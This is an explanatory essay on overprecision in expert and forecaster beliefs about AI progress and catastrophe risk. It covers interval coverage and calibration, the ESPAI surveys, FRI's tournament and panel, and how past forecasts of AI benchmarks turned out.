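# Overprecision in Expert and Forecaster Beliefs about AI Risk

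## What is overprecision, and whose numbers about AI risk are at issue?

Overprecision is psychologists' term for being more certain that a belief is accurate than the evidence, or one's own record, warrants. They usually measure it by asking people for ranges. A student who is 90% sure that the Nile is between 3,000 and 5,000 kilometres long is wrong (it is more than 6,600), but one miss is little evidence of overprecision, since people whose 90% confidence is justified still miss one time in ten. If she gives a hundred such ranges and misses fifty times, she is overprecise.

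Over the past decade, critics have called forecasts about artificial intelligence overprecise. AI researchers and trained forecasters have estimated when machines will be able to do all human work and the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom). Most of the figures in circulation come from three projects. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same panel repeatedly. Both FRI projects include superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

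The people who collect these numbers do not claim that they are very accurate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth publishing because every AI policy already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but it leaves open whether the respondents were surer of their answers than was justified.

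### Credence, interval, coverage, calibration

A credence is a probability that measures how strongly a person believes a claim. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 70% should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A point probability is a single number given as the chance of an event, such as a 5% chance of extinction.

A subjective interval is a range for an unknown quantity together with the probability someone assigns to the true value falling inside it. AI forecasters often give one without using the term. A researcher who assigns a 10% chance to some milestone arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance to it arriving by 2060 has given an 80% interval from 2030 to 2060.

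Coverage is the share of such intervals that turn out to contain the truth. If a forecaster gives 50 80% intervals and 24 of them contain the truth, her coverage is 48%; well-judged intervals would have contained it about 40 times. Calibration is the broader notion of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain on 40 days is well calibrated for those days if it rains on about 12 of them.

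A person can have good calibration or coverage while knowing little. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Similarly, someone whose ranges are wide enough to include any conceivable answer has 100% coverage. Low coverage therefore means that someone's ranges were too narrow for what they knew, not that they knew little.

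### Three things called overconfidence

Much confusion about overconfident experts arises because "overconfidence" covers three different errors, which *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got eight questions right but got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, as when the student is 95% sure that her score is between seven and nine.

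Moore and Healy showed that the first two errors often run in opposite directions. Their participants took short trivia quizzes, some easy and some hard, and guessed their own and other people's scores. On hard quizzes people overestimated their own scores but believed they had done worse than others, and on easy quizzes the pattern reversed. This happens because people have imperfect information about themselves and even worse information about everyone else. Suppose students expect to get five out of ten on a typical quiz, and everybody gets two on a hard one. A student can tell the quiz was hard but knows only roughly how she did, so she lowers her guess for herself to three. She knows less about the others, so she lowers her guess for them only to four. She has overestimated her own score by one point and placed herself one point below people with whom she tied.

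Overprecision was the most persistent of the three errors in their work, and it is the one that matters for AI forecasts. It can occur without the other two. A researcher may believe that her colleagues forecast better than she does and still give a range of dates that is far too narrow. A famous scientist's belief that he is the best judge in the field is at most evidence of overplacement, since some people really are better judges than their peers.

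### What happens when people give ranges

In the classic experiment, reported in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, to give ranges for factual quantities wide enough that the truth should fall outside only 2% of the time. It fell outside more than 40% of the time. After the students saw how badly they had done, their next ranges still missed roughly a fifth of the time. Later experimenters repeated this with other questions and confidence levels, and Moore and Healy summarize the results by saying that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

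Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that such ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. If a person's errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval should extend about 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the best guess. An interval 40% as wide extends only about 0.51 and contains the truth about 39% of the time. Soll and Klayman also found that the size of the effect depended heavily on how they asked for the range, and that people were much less overconfident when they only had to choose between two answers and say how sure they were. So the ranges people write down may understate the doubt they feel, and part of the error comes from putting uncertainty into numbers.

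Experience and high stakes do not remove overprecision. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns, collected from senior financial executives over ten years. The market's actual return fell inside the executives' 80% intervals 36% of the time. These forecasts are not independent, because all the executives who answered in one quarter were forecasting the same market, and a single crash makes hundreds of them wrong at once. The data therefore amount to only a few dozen separate tests. Still, a gap of 44 points is hard to attribute to a few bad quarters.

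Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, studied economists who take part in a long-running quarterly survey about the American economy. On average, these forecasters were 53% confident in their forecasts and right 23% of the time. By contrast, the weather forecasters whom Murphy and Winkler tested in the 1970s gave ranges for the next day's temperature that were right about as often as their stated confidence implied. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI don't get such quick feedback, which is one reason to expect them to be more like the economists.

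This is only an expectation, though. Students who guess the lengths of rivers could have looked up the answers, while an AI researcher is guessing at something nobody knows. There is separate evidence on how often ranges about AI progress have contained the true value.

### Why a date can be wrong and a 5% cannot

A forecaster's range for a quantity can be checked against the outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of its LEAP panel that included a question about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR tracks the length of software task, counted in the time a human expert would need, that the best model completes with 80% success. The median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the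 year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and members of the public expected 3. After the year ends, anyone can compare these forecasts with METR's measurement and see whose ranges contained it. One miss doesn't show that a forecaster is overprecise, but after thirty such questions we can check whether about 80% of the forecaster's 80% ranges contained the outcome.

Intervals for dates can also be checked, though the wait may be long. A researcher who gives an 80% interval of 2027 to 2035 for some milestone has missed if it hasn't happened by the end of 2035.

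Consider a forecast that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives, forecasters who said 1%, 5% or 20% will all have seen the outcome they thought most likely. Survival is 99% likely under the 1% forecast and 95% likely under the 5% forecast, so it favours 1% over 5% by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence. It favours 5% over 20% by a factor of about 1.19, which is still weak evidence.

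With a hundred comparable cases, we could tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, because we would expect about five disasters at 5% and one at 1%. But humanity develops advanced AI for the first time only once. Coverage doesn't apply to a single probability for a one-time event, and the probability's calibration can be assessed only by pooling it with many other forecasts by the same person.

FRI designed the XPT with pooling in mind. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament put long-run questions about extinction beside dozens of shorter-run ones, so that researchers could later measure whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030 and 2050. FRI reports the first known outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Comparing short-run and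 long-run accuracy tests the forecasters but not the extinction forecast itself. It is useful if short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has doubted that long-range forecasts would be useful.

### How a probability of catastrophe can still claim too much

A probability of catastrophe can be overprecise, and people can debate whether it is without waiting until 2100. Applied to such a probability, "overprecise" has three senses, each of which calls for different evidence.

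In one sense, an overprecise number is one that is more extreme than the evidence warrants. A person who starts at 50% and ends at 99% must have found evidence that is 99 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who says 99% for extinction should be able to say what that evidence is. So should someone who says one in a million, but that case is harder to argue because people dispute what the starting probability should be. A very small probability is often well founded, as it is for a lottery ticket, which is one among millions. Much of the disagreement between people who give high and low numbers is about whether extinction by AI resembles the lottery ticket or an open question with a few plausible answers. Calling a probability too extreme therefore always requires a judgment about the evidence.

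A person can also give a more precise number than she can justify. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 7.3% seems to claim that 6% and 9% are worse answers. If she cannot give any reason to prefer 7.3% to 5% or 10%, the extra precision is unfounded. This fault is separate from extremity, because she might still be right that the chance is low but serious. The mean answer in the latest ESPAI, 18.3%, is not an example of it, because the decimal comes from averaging many answers and no researcher need have given so exact a number.

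The third sense is instability under equivalent questions. If a person says 5% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, she holds neither belief as precisely as the number suggests. The most alarming result comes from a side study to the XPT. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public with college degrees about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways, and those who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave answers almost a million times lower. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A reader correctly replied that an effect that large can shrink a good deal and still matter.

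Each of these faults can occur alone. A person may answer 0.01% however the question is worded, round the number sensibly, and still be far more certain than the evidence justifies.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

ESPAI is the source of the figure that newspapers quote most, and its design explains a good deal about how much readers can infer from that figure. AI Impacts selects experts by where they recently published, not by reputation. It collects the names of everyone who published at certain conferences in the previous year, finds as many email addresses as it can and emails each person. In 2016 the conferences were NIPS (now called NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main meetings in machine learning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 authors replied, or 21%. In 2022 a random half of the authors at the same two conferences received the survey,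 and 738 people answered, about 17%. For 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

AI Impacts sent out the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account of the results, notes that the answers were more than 18 months old by the time they were published. It also reports that the survey team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at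 the conferences from which it draws.

With a response rate of 10 to 20%, people worried about AI may be overrepresented among respondents. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to this concern for its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress in general terms but not risk, respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most importantly, respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group, 5%. If alarm had driven participation, we would expect their median to be lower. This does not settle whether authors at these conferences are the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but have no known unusual skill at forecasting.

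Survey respondents forecast human-level AI under two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it. Half the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give probabilities for fixed dates. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The headline year is when the average curve crosses 50%. For HLMI, it was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second (2059 as first published, before a change in the data cleaning), 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. For FAOL, it has been much later in every survey, most recently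 2098.

The average curve is very wide, but its width may reflect disagreement among researchers rather than each researcher's own uncertainty. If one researcher were sure that HLMI would come between 2030 and 2034, and another were just as sure that it would come between 2070 and 2090, their average curve would stretch from 2030 to 2090 even though neither had serious doubts. Finding out whether individuals are overprecise therefore requires looking at their individual ranges.

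Another kind of published range has even less to do with what any respondent believes. The band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average forecast narrowed between 2022 and 2023, and they point out that this happened because they had more respondents, not because the predictions had moved closer together. FRI also publishes 95% confidence intervals for the XPT's median estimates of extinction risk, and in some groups the upper end is only two or three times the lower. Those intervals show how precisely the sample estimates the typical participant's answer, not how unsure that participant was.

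Since 2022, ESPAI's main question on catastrophe has asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents, chosen at random, get one of two variants. One specifies that the cause is human inability to control advanced AI, and the other, new in 2023, adds a limit of 100 years. The 2016 survey had no such question, but it asked people to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for that worst category was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

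The 2022 medians for the two direct questions, 5% and 10%, came from 149 and 162 people. In 2023 the samples were much larger, 1,321 and 661, and the medians were the same, with 5% for the version that had a time limit. In the December 2024 survey the median for the main question doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is a reason for caution about the doubling. When people answer in round numbers, the median falls on one of them and jumps when a few people cross the middle. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in the latest round, with the three versions of the question pooled, gave 10% or more. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version. A shift of a few percentage points in that share can therefore move the median from 5% to 10%.

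The researchers' estimates vary widely around the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the latest round as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher.

### The tournament and the panel

From June to October 2022, the XPT's 169 participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. They could earn money for accurately predicting other people's views and for persuading them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that after four months neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

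The Forecasting Research Institute's full report on the tournament lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses those numbers; the report is the better authority. The report divides the experts into AI specialists, specialists in other dangers, and people who study extinction risk in general, and the medians of these groups differ. The median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The better-known figures, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, are for extinction from all causes, though people sometimes quote them as if they were about AI.

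FRI recruited its participants, so the tournament has no response rate like that of a survey, but some participants dropped out. A commenter on FRI's announcement puts attrition at 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, and argues that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusual to begin with. The report's figures lend this some support. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. This does not make the experts' estimates wrong, but the 3% is the view of some volunteers and not of a profession.

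LEAP is the newest of the three. When it started in 2025, FRI had signed up about 340 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. ESPAI surveys a new set of authors each time, so its results can change because different people answer. LEAP's participants stay largely the same, so it is better for tracking changes of opinion. Most of its questions concern outcomes that can be observed, such as benchmark scores or the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 (the experts' forecast was 18% and the public's median was 10%, according to Portfolio). In the spring of 2026, FRI also asked for the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, as insider.gr (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports.

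On some LEAP questions, experts predict the panel's own future opinions, because no measurement will ever settle the matter. On one such question, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. This is not the probability of rapid progress, since a person could be almost certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the figure as that probability and corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to an exchange under its *Introducing LEAP*.

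The table compares the sources. For ESPAI, the years are when the average curve reaches 50%, and the percentages are medians.

| Source | Who was asked | Number and response rate | Catastrophe in question | Headline figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, e.g. human extinction | HLMI 2061, FAOL 2138; catastrophe 5% |
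| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 (about 17%) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, through AI | HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164; catastrophe 5%, or 10% if from loss of control |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2022, plus a version limited to 100 years | HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116; catastrophe 5%, 10% from loss of control, 5% within 100 years |
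| ESPAI 2024 (published 2026) | Authors at six AI venues | 2,052 replies (10%), 1,580 analysed | As in 2023 | HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098; catastrophe 10% |
| XPT 2022 | Recruited experts and superforecasters | 80 and 89; no response rate | By 2100, because of AI: extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), or more than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Extinction: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38%. 10% dead: 12% and 2.1% |
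| LEAP, since 2025 | Standing panel of experts, superforecasters and public | About 340, 60 and 1,400 at the start; no response rate | AI kills at least 10% of the world's population | AGI, if it comes before 2100: experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

The percentages can't be compared directly because the definitions in the fourth column differ. ESPAI's main question has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The XPT's extinction question has a deadline of 2100 and counts only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The same person could consistently answer 10% to the first and 3% to the second if she thought that losing control was likelier than extinction, or that most of the danger lay after 2100. Differing definitions can't explain why the median for the XPT's AI experts is about eight times that for its superforecasters,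 since both groups answered the same question.

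## When people give ranges for AI progress, how often does the truth fall inside?

The most direct test of AI forecasters' ranges so far is a survey about a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, invited people to forecast where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people remained after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later compared the forecasts with what happened.

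Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

For seven quantities, respondents gave a best guess and could add an 80% interval. Five were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning engineering problems, scored on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from Python software projects, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer jobs such as adding page numbers to a document,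 and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. The other two were the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
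| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 2% | about 0.6% | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| AI lab revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |

Multiplying the shares by the counts gives about 702 of 906 intervals that contained the true value, or 77%, three points short of the 80% that respondents claimed. On the five benchmarks alone, coverage was 81%. The financial executives who forecast the stock market also claimed 80%, but their coverage was 36%.

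This is a good result for the forecasters, but the 906 intervals are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question added a valid interval. People who volunteer a range are probably more used to thinking about uncertainty than people who don't, so the whole group might have done worse.

The 906 intervals also cover only seven questions, and intervals for the same question tend to hit or miss together because they face the same outcome, as all 149 RE-Bench intervals do. If we count each question as one observation, the average share of intervals containing the truth is 77%, but the shares vary so much between questions that this average is uncertain by about ten points either way. The data would fit a true coverage of 67%, which would mean the ranges were too narrow, or 87%, which would mean they were too wide.

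The seven observations may not be independent. All the questions concern 2025, and Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath rise and fall with scores on the other three benchmarks. If AI progress had stalled that year, forecasters would probably have missed on all five in the same direction. The forecasts also depended heavily on one event, OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined these two errors.

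The forecasts also looked only one year ahead, and respondents could see the current best score on each benchmark and, for most benchmarks, how well humans did. Someone forecasting when machines will be able to do every human job has no comparable starting point. Good ranges for next year's benchmark scores are therefore only weak evidence that people give good ranges for HLMI.

The grading also involved judgment. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and raised it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and it is unclear from its table of intervals which value the 85.8% coverage is based on. Even if just 60% of the OSWorld intervals contained the higher value, pooled coverage would fall only from 77% to about 74%. The OSWorld developers had also changed most of the benchmark's tasks in July 2025, so the final score was partly for a different test. According to AI Futures Project's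 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland, one of the survey's designers, decided how to grade the outcomes and chose the scoring method. Because he had also submitted forecasts, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

### Where the ranges missed

Forecasters had the lowest coverage on Cybench and revenue, and in both cases part of the error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which would give 72% from the correct starting score, still ten points below the outcome. Epoch AI suggests that the remaining gap arose because some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

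The survey materials gave a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even the best forecasters missed this growth. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

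The revenue intervals contained the outcome 58% of the time, even though it was almost twice the median forecast. A typical respondent who gave a range must have allowed for much faster growth than they expected. The ranges were not especially narrow, and those that missed did so mostly because they were centered too low.

### Carlini's survey and the overlap rule

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran a similar survey at almost the same time and reached a much gloomier conclusion. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions on AI in the coming years. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with probabilities. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

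*AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) concludes that Carlini's readers were overconfident, although none of the outcomes were known when he analysed their answers. For example, one question asked what percentage of the other participants in programming contests the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat by 2027. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but many chose narrow ranges that did not overlap. Carlini writes that at most half of the respondents can therefore be right, whatever the outcome.

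In general, when people give intervals for the same quantity, coverage cannot exceed the largest share of intervals that contain any one value. Let s(x) be the share of intervals that contain x. If the true value is t, coverage is s(t), which cannot be larger than the maximum of s. We can calculate this ceiling from the intervals alone, before we know the true value.

Suppose five people answer the question about programming contests with 90% intervals:

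| Person | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 50% |
| Ben | 40% | 70% |
| Chloe | 45% | 85% |
| Dev | 80% | 95% |
| Eva | 90% | 99% |

No value lies in more than three of the five ranges, so coverage can be at most 60%. It reaches 60% if the AI system beats 47% of the participants, because values between 45% and 50% lie in Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's ranges. If the system beats 75%, only Chloe is right and coverage is 20%. If it beats 92%, only Dev and Eva are right and coverage is 40%. Five people whose 90% confidence was justified would be right 4.5 times on average, so the group is certain to fall short on this question whatever the result.

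If at most half of a group's 90% intervals contain the answer to a single question, that doesn't prove the group is overprecise in general, since people with justified 90% confidence are sometimes wrong together. But this cannot happen often. If everyone's 90% intervals are well judged, about 10% of all intervals miss over many questions. If at least half missed on more than a fifth of the questions, those misses alone would exceed 10% of all intervals. Carlini gives the upper limit on the share of correct intervals for only one question, but he reports that the overconfidence is consistent across all of them. If the limits for most of the other questions are near one half, his readers' 90% intervals cannot have been well judged.

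One objection is that respondents may have interpreted the questions differently. "Off-the-shelf" and "widely recognized" are ambiguous, so two people with different contests in mind can give ranges that don't overlap and both be right about their own contest. This could explain some of the missing overlap, but it is less likely to explain it for every question in the survey. Comparing the ceilings for clearly and loosely worded questions would help test this.

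A low ceiling guarantees poor coverage, but coverage can also be poor when the ceiling is high. If Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva had all answered "between 40% and 60%", the ceiling would be 100%, but all five would be wrong if the system beat 90% of participants. Before the outcome is known, this test can't reveal a mistaken assumption that the whole group shares.

Carlini's respondents seem much more overprecise than AI Digest's, probably in part because they forecast two to five years ahead instead of one. Over one year, most people's forecasts stay fairly close to the current score, so their ranges overlap. Over several years, people who disagree about the speed of progress arrive at very different numbers, and each needs a much wider range in case the others are right.

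AI Digest's forecasters may also have agreed with one another more than Carlini's readers did. Most of the forecasters expected rapid progress, so their ranges would tend to overlap, and this shared expectation was right about benchmarks in 2025. Carlini describes a wider spread of opinion among his readers, from people who expect AI to put everyone out of work to people who think language models will never be useful. When a group is so divided, many members must be wrong, and their ranges will contain the truth only if they are wide enough to include the other camp's answers.

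The format probably mattered too. AI Digest's respondents could answer a question without giving an interval, so mostly people who were comfortable with ranges gave one. In Carlini's survey, half the questions could only be answered with a range. Carlini also asked for 90% intervals, while AI Digest asked for 80%. If people give roughly the same range at either confidence level, the group asked for 90% will look more overprecise even if its ranges are equally good.

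### Too narrow, or centred in the wrong place

An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 60%, gives an 80% interval from 50% to 70%, and the score turns out to be 78%. Her interval would have contained the score if she had doubled its width, to between 40% and 80%, or if she had kept the width and moved the centre to 70%, so we can't tell from this one miss which correction she needed.

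Many misses together can show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Suppose she gives 80% intervals for 30 unrelated quantities and 15 outcomes fall outside them, when she should expect about six. If eight of those outcomes are above her ranges and seven are below, her centres are fine on average and her ranges are too narrow. If 14 are above and one is below, she systematically expects too little, and widening her ranges would be a clumsy correction.

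A forecaster with badly placed ranges can still be overprecise, because her ranges should also reflect her uncertainty about where to centre them. If she had good reason to suspect that her forecasting method might be wrong, her range should have been wide enough to allow for that. But a forecaster who keeps underestimating AI progress should expect more of it, which is different advice from telling someone with narrow ranges to widen them on every topic.

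The XPT's forecasts so far look more like they were centred on the wrong values. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

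| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance above its upper end. If we read each percentage as the chance of a result at least that good, three of the four outcomes would have landed above the 80% interval of a forecaster who agreed with the superforecasters, and only the Olympiad result would have landed above the interval of one who agreed with the experts. Every surprise was towards faster progress. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected devices that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the devices actually did. A general tendency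 to underestimate technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI.

The two groups' forecasts also show why narrower ranges do not always do worse. In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley compared their forecasts for 2024 in *AI forecasting two years in*. The results were not yet in, so he used the latest crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, as a stand-in for the truth. The crowd had a year's more information than the two groups. The experts had narrower ranges than the superforecasters, measured from the median to the 95th percentile (the value that a forecaster gives only a 5% chance of exceeding). But the Metaculus crowd gave MATH a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters'. For MMLU the chances were 30% and 50%. The experts did better despite their narrower ranges because those ranges were closer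 to the Metaculus forecast.

The experts' ranges were narrow partly because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. Their median for MATH was 80%, which left at most 20 points above it, and their 95th percentile was 95%.

Steinhardt also describes the superforecasters' early error on MATH, when they gave only a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% by 2024. In July 2022 Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and by the end of June 2023 another model had reached 69.6%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts before the tournament ended, but their first ranges show that people can be confident an outcome won't happen shortly before it does. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better at this stage partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

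Sometimes the method of collecting forecasts makes ranges too narrow. In 2021 Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. For MATH in mid-2022 they predicted 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. One of the forecasters commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. He thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. For MMLU, where the result was also far above the forecast, he gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have contained it. So the limit may have caused the MMLU miss, but probably not the larger MATH miss.

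### Why four linked surprises count for less than four independent ones

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives the chance of all four outcomes only if the outcomes are independent. In that case, the chance would be 9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%, or about one in 32,000. Someone who gives such a low probability to what happens is almost certainly overconfident. The same calculation for the experts gives about one in 500.

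However, the outcomes were not independent. Three of the four are tests on which language models improved quickly after 2022, and both MATH and the Olympiad involve competition mathematics. If language models improve faster than expected, all four surprises are likely. In the extreme case where a single underlying event determined all four outcomes, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters (about one in 43) and 8.6% for the experts (about one in 12).

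The truth is between these extremes, and probably closer to the second. A one-in-43 surprise is still a good reason to think that the superforecasters gave too little weight to rapid progress. For the experts, a one-in-12 surprise is weak evidence of any error. We learn little from either result about how these people would do on questions unrelated to the pace of language models.

Questions about when something will happen tend to reveal forecasts that were too late before they reveal forecasts that were too early. The Olympiad question could be settled as soon as an AI system won gold. If none had done so by 2025, the question would still be open, and someone who had expected slow progress would not yet have been proved right. The MATH and MMLU questions had fixed dates, so they do not have this problem.

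The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about long-run risk.

### ESPAI's forecasts of milestones

ESPAI has the longest record of ranges for AI progress. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a high school history essay. Researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone, so their ranges are 80% intervals. The blogger Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He calls the ranges 90% intervals, but he also writes that researchers saw less than a 10% chance of an event coming before the range began, which fits an 80% interval.

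By Alexander's count, only one outcome had fallen outside the researchers' 2016 ranges. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the count, and it hadn't. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others.

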